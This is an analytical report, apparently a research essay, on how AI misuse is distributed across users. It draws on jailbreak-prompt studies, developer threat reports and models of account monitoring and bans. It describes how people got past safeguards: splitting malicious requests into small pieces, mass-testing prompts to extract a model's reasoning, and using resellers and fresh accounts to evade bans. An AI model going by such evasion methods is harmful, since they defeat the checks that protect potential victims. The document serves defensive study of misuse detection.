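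Kumar and colleagues defined the types mainly by the proportion of an account's comments that were toxic, not by the number, so this result doesn't show that the worst accounts hardly matter. A typical serial abuser posted only 25 comments, of which 18% (about five) were toxic, while a typical occasional abuser posted 521, of which 2.4% (about 13) were toxic. The occasional abusers did more of the harm because they posted so much more.

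Misuse looks more concentrated when measured by the number of toxic comments. The median abusive account posted six, while the mean was about 15. About 16,000 accounts, fewer than 2% of the abusive ones, posted at least 100 each. Together they wrote at least 1.6 million toxic comments, which is at least 11% of the total and probably a good deal more.

An AI developer has the same choice between looking for accounts with a high proportion of harmful queries and looking for accounts with a large number of them. If it goes by proportion, it will find users who send mostly harmful queries, some of whom send very few, but it may miss a programmer who sends thousands of legitimate queries and 50 harmful ones. Banning heavy but mostly harmless users could also remove a lot of legitimate use, since the abusive accounts on Reddit wrote a third of all its comments.

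Insults may be a poor model for most AI misuse. Many arise in the heat of an argument, when almost anyone can lose their temper once, and Kumar and colleagues found that the great majority of toxic exchanges between two accounts never recurred. Asking a chatbot to undress a stranger or write malware is more deliberate. Far fewer people do it, and those who do may be more inclined to do it again.

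### A few producers serving many people

In some forms of misuse, a few people make material for a larger audience. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where people request AI-made sexual images of real people and others supply them. Over 41 days they counted 24,105 such images and videos. Sixty-one named users, each with at least five items, posted 4,981 of them, or 21%. The most prolific user posted 780, and the top ten posted about 3,260 in total.

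The 61 heaviest producers must have posted at least 21% of the material, and their share could be far higher if some of the heaviest post anonymously. Nearly 91% of posts on the board carry no name, so the data can't show how many people posted the other 79%.

These producers also make images for other people. Cui and colleagues counted 16,876 requests and found a matching image or video for 23% of them. If the producers used a company's model, its logs would show a few very active accounts but not the people who wanted the images. Stopping a producer would interrupt the supply to many people, though some would presumably turn to another producer. Seventeen of the 61 also gave others practical advice on making such images themselves. Much of the production in this community used models that anyone can download and run at home, which leaves the developer without logs to examine or accounts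 to close.

Jailbreaks spread in a similar way. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared on forums, chat servers and websites by the end of 2023. Of the 803 accounts that shared them, 632 did so only once. Another 28 shared prompts over more than 100 days, averaging nine each, and the most prolific account shared 36 in 250 days. These data cover models that developers have long since replaced, and they count accounts that published prompts, not attempts to use them.

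Zhao and colleagues searched the WildChat logs for seven well-known jailbreak prompts and found that many users had pasted in exact copies from the internet. The most used prompt appeared 3,903 times, from 211 users, or about 18 times each. The one with the most users appeared 2,337 times, from 531 users, or about four times each. These averages don't show whether one person accounted for most of the uses, but hundreds of people relied on a method somebody else had written, so a single fix by the developer could have stopped many of them at once.

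The two prompts that worked least often, in 16% and 38% of uses, were also the two that people repeated least. The other five worked in more than 60%. Seven prompts are too few to establish a pattern, but the obvious explanation is that people keep using what works. Some of the heaviest users in a log may be heavy users because the safeguards block them least often, unlike users who persist through hundreds of refusals.

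### Which harms look concentrated

People seem to repeat misuse most when they want an endless supply of something, as with sexual fiction. A small group of people makes many sexualised images of real people, and a much larger group makes one or a few each, so a developer has to deal with both. Abusive comments come from a broader population, although the heaviest posters probably write more than the published groupings suggest.

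We cannot safely assume that any of these patterns hold for someone who wants to build a biological weapon. That person may need only a limited set of answers and then have no reason to return. They may also be careful enough to split their questions among several accounts, or skilled enough to need few attempts. But if safeguards work, the person may send far more queries than they otherwise would.

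No public log is large enough to establish how concentrated serious misuse is. WildChat contains conversations from 204,736 IP addresses. If each address were one person and WildChat's users were typical, finding nobody who was seriously trying to cause mass casualties would still be compatible with one such person in every 68,000 users, or about 10,000 people on a service with 700 million. Finding one or two such people would give almost no information about how unevenly attempts are spread among the rest. Developers have far larger logs, but what they publish about serious misuse consists mostly of selected cases.

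## What developers' threat reports show

AI developers publish threat reports about misuse they have found and stopped. The reports link accounts to the people behind them, which outside researchers can rarely do. A threat report can show that one person attacked dozens of organisations with a model's help, but usually not how many other people tried something similar once and gave up.

### A year of banned accounts

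Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose these accounts from a larger number of bans because they had enough detail about what the users had done. They summarised each account's activity and matched the summary to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that cyberattackers use. This gave 13,873 recorded actions.

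That is an average of 16.7 actions per account, and the median account had 16 different techniques. An action here is a technique that appears in an account's summary, so somebody who wrote one malicious program may well have the same entry as somebody who wrote fifty. A small group of accounts could therefore have sent most of the queries even though the mean is close to the median. The study doesn't report queries per account, so it can't show whether the activity was heavy-tailed.

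The data are more informative about what people wanted from Claude, Anthropic's model. Users had it help write malware on 560 accounts (67.3%) but used it for lateral movement on only 54 (6.5%). Lateral movement means getting from one computer to others inside a network the user has already broken into.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, adding up points for the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. The share of accounts scoring at least medium rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may have contributed, and in principle it could explain the whole rise. The ratio of riskier accounts to low-risk ones rose from about 0.50 to 1.28. The same rise would appear if the attackers had not changed but investigators' chance of finding and documenting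 a riskier account, relative to a low-risk one, had become two and a half times as high.

Some evidence suggests that the attackers really changed. In the second half of the year, more of the recorded activity took place inside networks that people had already entered, and less was phishing (sending fake messages to trick people into giving up passwords). But this evidence comes from the same selected accounts. The study also gives only percentages for each half, not the number of accounts, so the number of riskier accounts may have risen by more or less than the percentages suggest.

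The study counts each account as one actor, so a skilled group with ten accounts would count as ten high-risk actors. A few such groups could noticeably change the shares.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the number of techniques an actor used was a poor predictor of risk, which may be the most useful result for a developer deciding which accounts to investigate. The correlation is 0.27, so the number of techniques explains only about 7% of the variation in risk scores. The least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. A state-sponsored espionage group got the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30. The group stood out because it had Claude carry out much of the operation with little human help.

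Guru and colleagues conclude that the highest-risk actors are not always the most prolific. This is plausible, but they measured the range of techniques, not the number of attempts. Leaving out accounts with too little detail may also have weakened the correlation, since it probably removed many people who tried one simple thing and left.

### One company behind thousands of accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and contains the clearest examples of one actor with many accounts. In these examples, as in the campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February 2026, companies secretly trained their own models on Claude's answers, which is known as illicit distillation.

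Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. At the peak, Alibaba made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. It used two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, which contained nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba switched to the second. Anthropic doesn't give the size of the second pool, so the total is unknown.

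The table sets this campaign beside the four others for which Anthropic gives totals. The daily averages treat May to July as 92 days.

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
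| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Alibaba made about 80% of the exchanges in the table, but only about 55% if we compare daily averages. The gap is so large because Anthropic counted DeepSeek's exchanges for just two weeks. The largest user's share is hard to interpret unless all users are counted over the same period. One company also dominated the February campaigns, with Anthropic attributing over 13 million of the roughly 16 million exchanges to MiniMax.

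The individual accounts often looked much less extreme. Over ten days, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six per account per day. The average ChatGPT user sent nearly four messages a day in July 2025, so many of Moonshot's accounts may have looked like fairly active ordinary users. Alibaba's accounts, however, averaged up to about 860 exchanges on the busiest day. A rule that flagged accounts with more than 100 queries a day might have caught most of Alibaba's accounts and almost none of Moonshot's.

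Some accounts also carried traffic for several actors. Anthropic found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi in accounts that Alibaba was using, because all three bought access through the same kind of reseller. Many of the requests that Moonshot sent came from its own customers, who thought they were using Moonshot's model. One such customer, probably linked to the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a single person. In Anthropic's logs, this customer's misuse was a tiny part of Moonshot's campaign.

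One of the companies (Anthropic doesn't say which) sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each trying a different approach, to find out which methods would get it to reveal its reasoning. Claude rejected the vast majority. The company then ran a larger campaign using the methods that had worked, so the success rate in the trial was a poor guide to the success rate afterwards.

Distillation campaigns are weak evidence that other kinds of misuse are as concentrated, because training a model takes an unusually large number of answers. Someone planning an attack may need a few dozen.

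### Long campaigns by a few people

The same report describes several people who did serious damage more or less alone. In spring 2026, one French-speaking activist used Claude to attack European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the activist had broken into at least 14. The activist took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform, including data on people's political opinions.

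The campaign ran for a month entirely on API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so a log of queries by account would have attributed the activist's attempts to those customers. In another case, criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion group stole a key from one victim and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. In both cases, a count of offending accounts would include the keys' legitimate owners and might miss the attackers.

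The ShinyHunters case also shows that the number of actors can depend on judgement. The operators appeared to work separately, with their own tools, but Anthropic gave them a single case label because it considered them part of the same operation. Counting each operator as an actor would have made the same activity look less concentrated.

Another person, in Bangladesh, used 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news. The person's software requested batches of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image descriptions, for a total of at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image descriptions. That is at least 100 batches, or three to four per account if they were spread evenly. An investigator who looked at one account at a time might have mistaken them for 29 different people who each requested a little fake news.

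Anthropic linked nine accounts to a group of freelancers in Russia who were developing software for attack drones, but eight of the accounts contained only ordinary freelance work. The group therefore counts as one actor developing a weapon, while a count by account shows only one in nine involved.

In one case, Anthropic reports a refusal rate for a single actor. An Iranian user with 16 free accounts wanted spyware, and Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. The user still built a working program, because the safeguards were less consistent when the user asked for the work in smaller pieces.

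Other cases show that the amount of activity may reveal little about the harm. One subscriber, probably an independent consultant, used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service that covers about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, but the system runs on the customer's own computers and no longer needs Claude. A per-user count treats this case and a teenager's first piece of malware as one success each.

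In biology, one account was a reseller's relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them spent about an hour drafting a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The research could help to weaken such viruses or to make them more dangerous. This use worried Anthropic, although it doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm. If that customer had used a private account instead of this very active one, the account might have looked like that of a light user with a legitimate project.

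### Networks of unknown size

OpenAI's reports cover more scams and propaganda, and they are vaguer about numbers. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says that OpenAI has disrupted and reported over 40 networks since February 2024, or about two a month on a service with hundreds of millions of users. This figure counts published cases, so it gives little idea of how many such networks exist.

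Three later OpenAI reports add individual cases. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes several scams and influence operations, which are covert attempts to sway public opinion. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* followed in June 2026, and *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* in July 2026. The table shows what OpenAI discloses about the size of some of these operations.

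| Operation | ChatGPT accounts | Other information about scale |
|---|---|---|
| Fake dating service, probably in Cambodia (February) | "a cluster", plus one API customer | Probably hundreds of victims a month |
| Articles on African politics, probably from Russia (February) | One | 53 articles online under one false name |
| Harassment of critics by Chinese law enforcement (February) | One | The user described hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts |
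| Two campaigns about US technology policy, probably from China (June) | Two clusters | Little or no response to most posts |
| Investment, romance and other scams, in Cambodia (July) | "a coordinated network" | Perhaps hundreds of targets |

OpenAI gives exact account counts only for operations that used one account. It describes others as clusters, which could mean five accounts or five hundred, so nobody outside OpenAI can calculate attempts per account or compare one operation with another. The figures for victims and staff come mostly from what the users typed, and OpenAI says it couldn't verify them.

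Even an exact count of accounts can understate the scale of an operation, as the case involving Chinese law enforcement shows. OpenAI counted one account, but its user was editing reports about an organisation with at least hundreds of people. In October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The reports also mentioned the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, which the organisation could run on its own computers.

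After a refusal, an actor can thus keep trying on another company's model, where the first company has no record of the attempts. Zhipu, one of the companies in the distillation table, switched from Anthropic's best-protected public model to an older Claude model and one from another American company because it thought those models' safeguards were weaker. An actor like this seems less persistent in each company's logs than it is.

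Some actors also return to the same company, and some appear in more than one company's cases. A Russian propaganda operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2024 had returned by OpenAI's October 2025 report, with more text and fewer images. In the same report, OpenAI links an operation that Anthropic had disrupted to an actor OpenAI had banned the year before. Microsoft and Anthropic have both described a campaign against hotel guests, which Anthropic attributes to a Russian espionage group. Adding up the companies' cases would therefore count some actors twice.

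OpenAI's investigators also found actors who divided their work. In one Korean-speaking group developing malware, each account seemed to focus on one technical task, and many of the requests would have been innocent in another setting. OpenAI says this is why it looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging messages in isolation.

The effects of individual queries are uneven too. A Russian operation generated seven social media posts with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them online. One had more than 150,000 views and another had 57, probably because the accounts that posted them had different numbers of followers. The Chinese law enforcement user reported that one unit had made over 50,000 posts on foreign platforms, and that fewer than 150 of them had received more than 300 shares or comments. If these figures are right, less than 0.3% of the posts reached that level. For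 propaganda, the share of harmful queries that a model answers may be only weakly related to the harm that results.

In one comparison across all its users, OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to commit them, and that they identify scams this way millions of times a month. These figures imply that people use it to commit scams at least several hundred thousand times a month, but OpenAI doesn't say how many people are responsible. Most of this use could come from a few scam centres whose staff translate messages all day, or from many small-time fraudsters.

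### Why detected misuse looks concentrated

Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases for its September report, and that they aren't typical of misuse. Even a complete list of the users a developer had caught would probably make misuse look more concentrated than it is, because people who try more often are easier to catch.

Suppose the developer has a 1% chance of noticing each attempt, independently of the others. A user who makes 300 attempts then has a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of being noticed at least once, compared with 1% for a user who makes one attempt. The table applies this to an invented population in which 10,000 people make one attempt each and ten people make 300 each. In this example, once the developer notices an account, it examines the account's whole history.

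| | Everyone who tried | Those the developer notices, on average |
|---|---|---|
| People with one attempt | 10,000 | 100 |
| People with 300 attempts | 10 | 9.5 |
| Attempts by all of them | 13,000 | about 2,950 |
| Average attempts per person | 1.3 | 27 |
| Heavy users' share of attempts | 23% | 97% |

A threat report based on the right-hand column would be accurate about every account it included. More than three-quarters of the attempts came from people who tried once, but the report's readers would conclude that a handful of people were responsible for nearly all misuse. They would also underestimate the number of people who tried by a factor of about 90.

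Even if the developer banned each account as soon as it noticed an attempt, the accounts it caught would still overstate the heavy users' share of attempts. The heavy users would make about 95 attempts each instead of 300, and their true share of all attempts would fall to about 9%, but they would still make about 89% of the attempts from caught accounts.

The bias is smaller when a single attempt is easy to notice. If each attempt had a 50% chance of being noticed and no one was banned, the heavy users' apparent share would be 38%, much closer to the true 23%. Developers monitor some subjects closely enough to reduce the bias. After its biology filter blocked a request for help with a grant application, Anthropic discovered a group of virologists using a covert platform. The chance of noticing an attempt is probably much lower for most scams and ordinary malware, where each request can look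 innocent.

Spreading attempts over many accounts hides that they come from one person. If someone makes 300 attempts from 300 accounts, the developer still has a 95% chance of noticing at least one account, but on average it notices three of them, each with one attempt.

Developers also learn about misuse from outsiders. OpenAI began investigating the scam network it reported in July 2026 after a lead from WhatsApp, and the articles about African politics after a lead from Meta. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from researchers. Outsiders are more likely to notice actors who contact many victims or publish a lot, and a company like WhatsApp would see no sign of someone who asks a chatbot how to make a poison and tells nobody.

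Investigators also select among the accounts they detect. Guru and colleagues needed enough detail to map each account's techniques, and a person who made one failed request would seldom provide it. The median of 16 techniques per account may therefore partly reflect which accounts had enough detail to map. In the invented population, if investigators could write a useful summary only for accounts with at least ten attempts, they would also leave out all 100 one-time users they had noticed.

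### Figures that would correct the bias

A developer that knew its chance of detecting users in each group could estimate the group's size by dividing the number it detected by that chance. In the example, 100 one-time users divided by 1% gives 10,000, and 9.5 heavy users divided by 95% gives 10. Survey statisticians use the same correction when some people are more likely than others to be sampled.

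The correction works poorly for one-time users, whom a developer is least likely to notice, since each one it notices stands for 100 others. If it noticed none, there could still be 300 of them, because it would have about a 5% chance of missing all 300. A developer that has never caught a one-time user seeking help with a biological weapon may have very few such users or may be unable to detect them.

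Developers already have most of the necessary figures. For each kind of harm, a developer could publish how many accounts made one attempt, two to nine, 10 to 99, and 100 or more, then repeat the counts after grouping accounts that belong to the same actor. The counts should include accounts that were only warned or flagged, because a table of bans would leave out most people who tried once. Publishing the total number of active users over the same period would let readers calculate rates per user. OpenAI has already published rates per user and per message for conversations about mental distress, so counting both ways is evidently feasible.

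The chance of detection is harder to estimate. A developer could have testers make known numbers of harmful attempts from ordinary-looking accounts, without telling its investigators, and record how many of those accounts the investigators noticed. It could also have people review a random sample of conversations that no system had flagged. The sample would need to be enormous for rare harms, but for scams and common malware, a moderate sample could be enough to show whether the developer misses half of one-time users or 99% of them.

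Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with hostile states' institutions and found roughly 35 separate research efforts in biology, most of them ordinary civilian science. Because the search covered a defined group and period, the result is more useful for estimating frequency than a selection of striking cases. It would be even more useful if Anthropic also reported how many people and queries were behind each effort.

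A company would need to check flags before counting them. If an automated filter wrongly flagged one conversation in 100,000, a service with 100 million conversations would have about 1,000 false alarms, and nearly all of the users involved would appear to have tried once. Publishing unchecked flags could therefore replace a bias towards heavy users with an equally serious bias towards apparent one-time attempts.

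Developers have a reason to keep some of this private, because exact detection rates would help attackers decide how many attempts they could risk. Broad ranges published some months later would reveal much less and would still distinguish a detection rate of 1% from one of 50%. Counts of users by number of attempts seem safer to publish, because an attacker learns little from knowing that 4,000 other people tried once. Those counts would be more useful than another dozen case studies to outsiders trying to judge how concentrated misuse is.

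## Monitoring and banning accounts

In account-level monitoring, the developer reviews an account's whole history instead of single queries or conversations. Each attempt gives the developer more evidence, so the method works best against persistent users. Whether a ban lowers the chance that someone succeeds depends on how early it comes and whether the person can open another account.

### From flagged queries to a flagged account

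Suppose an automated filter flags 30% of harmful attempts and 0.1% of ordinary queries. If the developer acted on every flag, it would act against nearly 10% of innocent users who send 100 queries (1 − 0.999^100). The developer could instead wait until an account has three flags. The table shows how likely different accounts are to reach three flags if flags are independent.

| What the account sends | Chance of at least three flags |
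|---|---|
| 1 harmful attempt | 0 |
| 10 harmful attempts | 62% |
| 30 harmful attempts | 99.8% |
| 100 ordinary queries | 0.015% |
| 5,000 ordinary queries | 88% |

This rule rarely affects light users, and it catches nearly everyone who makes 30 attempts. But it can't catch someone who tries once, and 80% of the offenders in Fontana and colleagues' sample of Grok conversations appeared only once. It also flags most innocent accounts that send 5,000 queries, so the developer would have to adjust it for how many queries each account sends. Even then, the same people would tend to get false flags repeatedly, and a toxicologist who routinely asks about poisons could get three in one morning.

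A more careful method weighs each query by how much more often malicious users send similar queries than ordinary users do. If that ratio is 20, three such queries multiply the odds that the user is malicious by 20³, or 8,000. Odds of 1 to 10,000 become 0.8 to 1, which is a probability of 44%. Ordinary queries count slightly in the user's favour. If each one multiplies the odds by 0.99, then 500 of them bring the probability back down to about 0.5%. That seems too generous, since someone planning an attack can also send many ordinary queries.

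In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem by keeping only each user's most suspicious queries. They focused on people who spread a harmful project over many requests that each look harmless. They simulated users with 10 to 400 queries each. A classifier scored every query, and a language model then judged whether the user was harmful from the 30 queries with the highest scores.

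The researchers measured detection by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. With Llama-3-70B, an openly available model, keeping the most suspicious queries raised the score from 0.71 to 0.86, which still means that about one pair in seven is ranked wrongly. With a smaller model that the researchers had trained on examples of these attacks, the score rose only from 0.76 to 0.79.

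A large number of harmless queries still weakened the defence and raised the false-alarm rate of every classifier tested. One likely reason is that an innocent user who sends many queries will also send some that look harmful. If 5% of harmless queries get high scores, a user who sends 400 harmless queries will have about 20 with high scores, enough to fill two-thirds of the list. The test was harder than real life in one respect, because its harmless users asked questions adapted from a test of hazardous knowledge, and most real users don't ask about such topics.

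*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tracks what a user has obtained, regardless of how the requests looked. Experts first list the components that each kind of harm requires. After every session, a language model checks only the assistant's outputs for these components. The system adds any it finds to the user's inventory and flags the user once the inventory covers a set fraction of any list. A repeated answer adds nothing to the inventory, whereas the earlier calculation for a project that needs five answers counted repeats.

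Isak and Dressman compared three detectors on 336 scenarios. In the table, F1 is a kind of average of precision and recall that is low if either one is low. The precision for *Magnet* can be calculated from its other two figures.

| What the detector examines | Share of attacks caught (recall) | Share of flags that were correct (precision) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 44.6% | 96.2% | 61.0% |
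| The 20 most suspicious messages from all sessions | 72.0% | 94.5% | 81.8% |
| An inventory of components (*Magnet*) | 75.0% | about 95% | 84.0% |

Looking across sessions clearly helped. The evidence that an inventory works better than a list of messages is weaker, because the difference of three percentage points in recall is only about five attacks if half the scenarios were attacks. The inventory may work better against persistent users, who often repeat themselves. When a history contained 25 copies of one session, *Magnet* caught 66% of attacks and the list of messages caught 43%, probably because the copies crowded out everything else in the list.

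If the inventory never shrinks, however, a web developer who builds login pages one year and email software the next may collect most of the components of a phishing kit. The method also covers only harms that experts have already broken into components, and Isak and Dressman generated attacks for just two, phishing and incendiary devices.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 simulated records of AI agents at work. Each record covers a single session, so the benchmark doesn't test monitors on account histories. Monitors that judged the agent's actions separated harmful records from harmless ones well, with areas under the curve of about 0.95 when the user was the attacker and 0.99 for prompt injections.

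The monitors did worse on timing. Pramod and colleagues set thresholds so that each monitor flagged at most 10% of harmless records. Among records where the user was the attacker, most monitors flagged 78% to 96% of the harmful ones. But the first flag came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the goal in only 14% to 50% of them, and nearly all the rest came too early. If one flag were enough to act on an account, a 10% false-alarm rate per session would also be useless, since 99.5% of innocent users would have at least one flag after 50 sessions (1 − 0.9^50).

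Pramod and colleagues also built records in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. On most models, the action-based monitors still flagged 28% to 48% of these records. The benchmark treats those flags as false alarms because no harm followed, but they may be the most useful ones for an account history, since a persistent user's record can consist mostly of refusals. As Isak and Dressman recommend, a developer could store what a user asked for separately from what the user got. The requests help to show intent, and the responses show how much progress the user has made.

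### Why most flagged users may be innocent

Suppose 1 user in 10,000 is malicious, and a monitor flags 90% of malicious users and 0.1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it flags 90 of the 100 malicious ones and about 1,000 innocent ones, so only about 8% of flagged users are malicious. For half of them to be malicious, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 0.1% to 0.009%.

By the same arithmetic, a detector's flags are much less reliable when attackers are rare than in a balanced laboratory test. About 95% of the flags from the detector in *Magnet* were correct, but its test set was balanced between attacks and harmless cases. If half were attacks, the detector flagged roughly 3.5% of the harmless ones. In a population with 1 malicious user in 10,000, only about 0.2% of its flags would then be correct. The true figure would probably be higher, because some of the harmless test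 cases were failed attacks, which are harder to tell from successful ones than ordinary conversations are.

Human review is the usual remedy. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), the company finds possible violations through automated systems and user reports, and staff may then review them. OpenAI can then warn the user, limit the account or close it. It considers the severity of the violation and any earlier ones, and the user can appeal. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes a similar combination of automated detection and user reports.

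If reviewers confirmed 90% of the malicious users in the example and wrongly confirmed 5% of the innocent ones, they would ban 81 malicious users and 50 innocent ones. That is far better than banning every flagged account, but more than a third of the bans would still be wrong. The workload would also be large, since a service with 700 million users would have about 760,000 flagged accounts to review. Warnings take less work and do less damage when mistaken, and whether the user carries on afterwards is further evidence. However, an attacker who receives a warning learns that the company has noticed.

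Anthropic publishes totals for bans and appeals on its Transparency Hub, a web page about its safety practices. The table combines the February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026 editions.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed on appeal | Reversals as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
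| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose nearly eightfold between the last two periods, while the share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled. If 10.6% of all 11.4 million bans were mistaken, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts in six months. That is probably too high, because people who did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal. But fewer than 4% of banned users appealed, and some innocent people surely went elsewhere instead. The 42,000 reversals are therefore closer to a minimum number of mistakes than to an estimate.

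The ban totals are an even worse guide to how many people attempt misuse. Anthropic doesn't break them down by reason, and it also bans accounts for breaking its commercial terms or for using Claude from a country it doesn't serve. One actor can lose thousands of accounts, as the distillation campaigns showed. The 832 accounts in Guru and colleagues' year-long study of cyberattackers equal less than 0.1% of the bans in the second half of 2025 alone.

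Mistaken bans can also happen in large batches. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a reply to a complaint mentions a mass suspension on 5 July 2026 that OpenAI later reported as resolved. The person complaining had lost an account a day earlier, so the general fix did not cover it. Reviewers could plan for the appeals produced by a steady false-alarm rate of 0.1%, but a single fault in the system can produce more appeals than they can handle.

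In a business, banning one person can stop everyone's work. In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, a customer describes their whole organisation losing access to Claude. The customer didn't know why, but wondered whether conversations about fertiliser had caused it. The company's separate API account kept working, but its administrators could no longer see the bills. This is only the customer's side, but it illustrates the objection that one careless or resentful employee could cut off a whole firm.

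A developer can partly answer this objection by acting against individuals within an organisation, which is the purpose of the customer identifiers that OpenAI recommends. It could also warn an administrator before closing a shared account, unless the danger is urgent. Neither measure helps if the organisation is a front for the misuse, since the warning would reach the people behind it.

### What a ban prevents

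Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, and each failed attempt has a 2% chance of getting the user banned. An attempt then ends in success 0.1% of the time and in a ban 1.998% of the time (99.9% × 2%). Otherwise the user tries again. The user's chance of succeeding before being banned is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 1.998), or about 4.8%. On average, the user stops after about 48 attempts. Without bans, a user willing to make 5,000 attempts would succeed 99.3% of the time.

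Someone who can open 20 accounts one after another gets 20 such chances and succeeds about 62% of the time (1 − 0.9523^20). The next table varies the chance that a failed attempt leads to a ban.

| Chance that a failed attempt brings a ban | Chance of success with one account | Chance of success with 20 accounts in turn |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 33% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 4.8% | 62% |
| 10% | 1.0% | 18% |
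| 50% | 0.2% | 4% |

Preventing people from returning can be as valuable as catching them sooner. Suppose a user has no limit on accounts but only a 50% chance of returning after each ban. At the 2% ban rate, the chance of eventual success is 0.0477 ÷ (1 − 0.9523 × 0.5), or about 9%. If the chance of returning is 95%, the chance of eventual success rises to 50%. Stopping half of returns therefore removes most of the benefit of having more accounts, but stopping one in 20 does little to hinder the user.

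The effect of bans also depends on the user's skill. A user with a 2% chance of success per attempt succeeds before the first ban about half the time. A user with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt has about a 0.1% chance of success even with 20 accounts. If most persistent users are like the second one, bans will remove a lot of harmful traffic from people who would have failed anyway, and the drop in traffic will overstate the drop in risk.

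Bans help least when a single answer is enough to cause harm, and more when it takes several. In the earlier example, a user who made 5,000 attempts had a 56% chance of at least five successes. With bans at the 2% rate and 20 accounts, that chance falls to about 0.5%, even if successful attempts never lead to a ban and the user keeps every answer. Bans also help more when each success does separate damage, as with the nine most active Grok users, who made a fifth of the confirmed images.

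These calculations treat a new account as free and each attempt as no better than the last. But a new account takes time and money, which is why Clymer and colleagues count bans as lost time. A person who has lost 19 accounts may also have learned something from each one, making the next attempt better.

### Coming back under another name

A large market has developed for replacing banned accounts. *Покупатели серого доступа к Claude принесли Anthropic до $2,3 млрд* (2026), an article in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti, describes middlemen who constantly look for replacements for blocked Claude accounts. According to its headline, buyers of this unofficial access brought Anthropic up to $2.3 billion. The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that several Chinese companies excluded by Anthropic's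 rules, including Ant Financial, also gained access.

Most of these buyers probably want help with programming. But resellers make monitoring and bans less effective against the few who want something harmful. Through a reseller, someone who would never have opened 20 accounts alone can effectively use that many. The reseller may spread one customer's queries across many accounts, so no single account's history contains enough evidence of misuse. When an account is banned, the reseller replaces it, and the customer may hardly notice.

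Enforcement also costs the developer money. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in the documents for its stock-market listing, estimated that customers who broke its rules brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic warned investors that tighter enforcement could slow its growth. The estimate weights customers by what they pay, so it doesn't measure the rate of misuse per user, and neither does the number of bans. It does show that a developer has a financial reason to tolerate some violations, and that Anthropic's bans had left a good deal of prohibited use in place.

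Brown and colleagues concede that people could evade their defence by switching accounts, but argue that each new account takes effort and may require a different payment method, and that frequent switching can itself look unusual. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts through payment details, devices or IP addresses. These links are imperfect for the same reasons that counting IP addresses is a poor way to count people. For example, a family may share a credit card.

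Identity checks make it harder for banned users to return. Anthropic says it checks identity to prevent abuse, enforce its policies and meet legal obligations, according to a help page reproduced in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* (2026). It asks some users to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities. If checks limited the person in the example to three accounts instead of 20, the chance of success would fall from 62% to about 14%.

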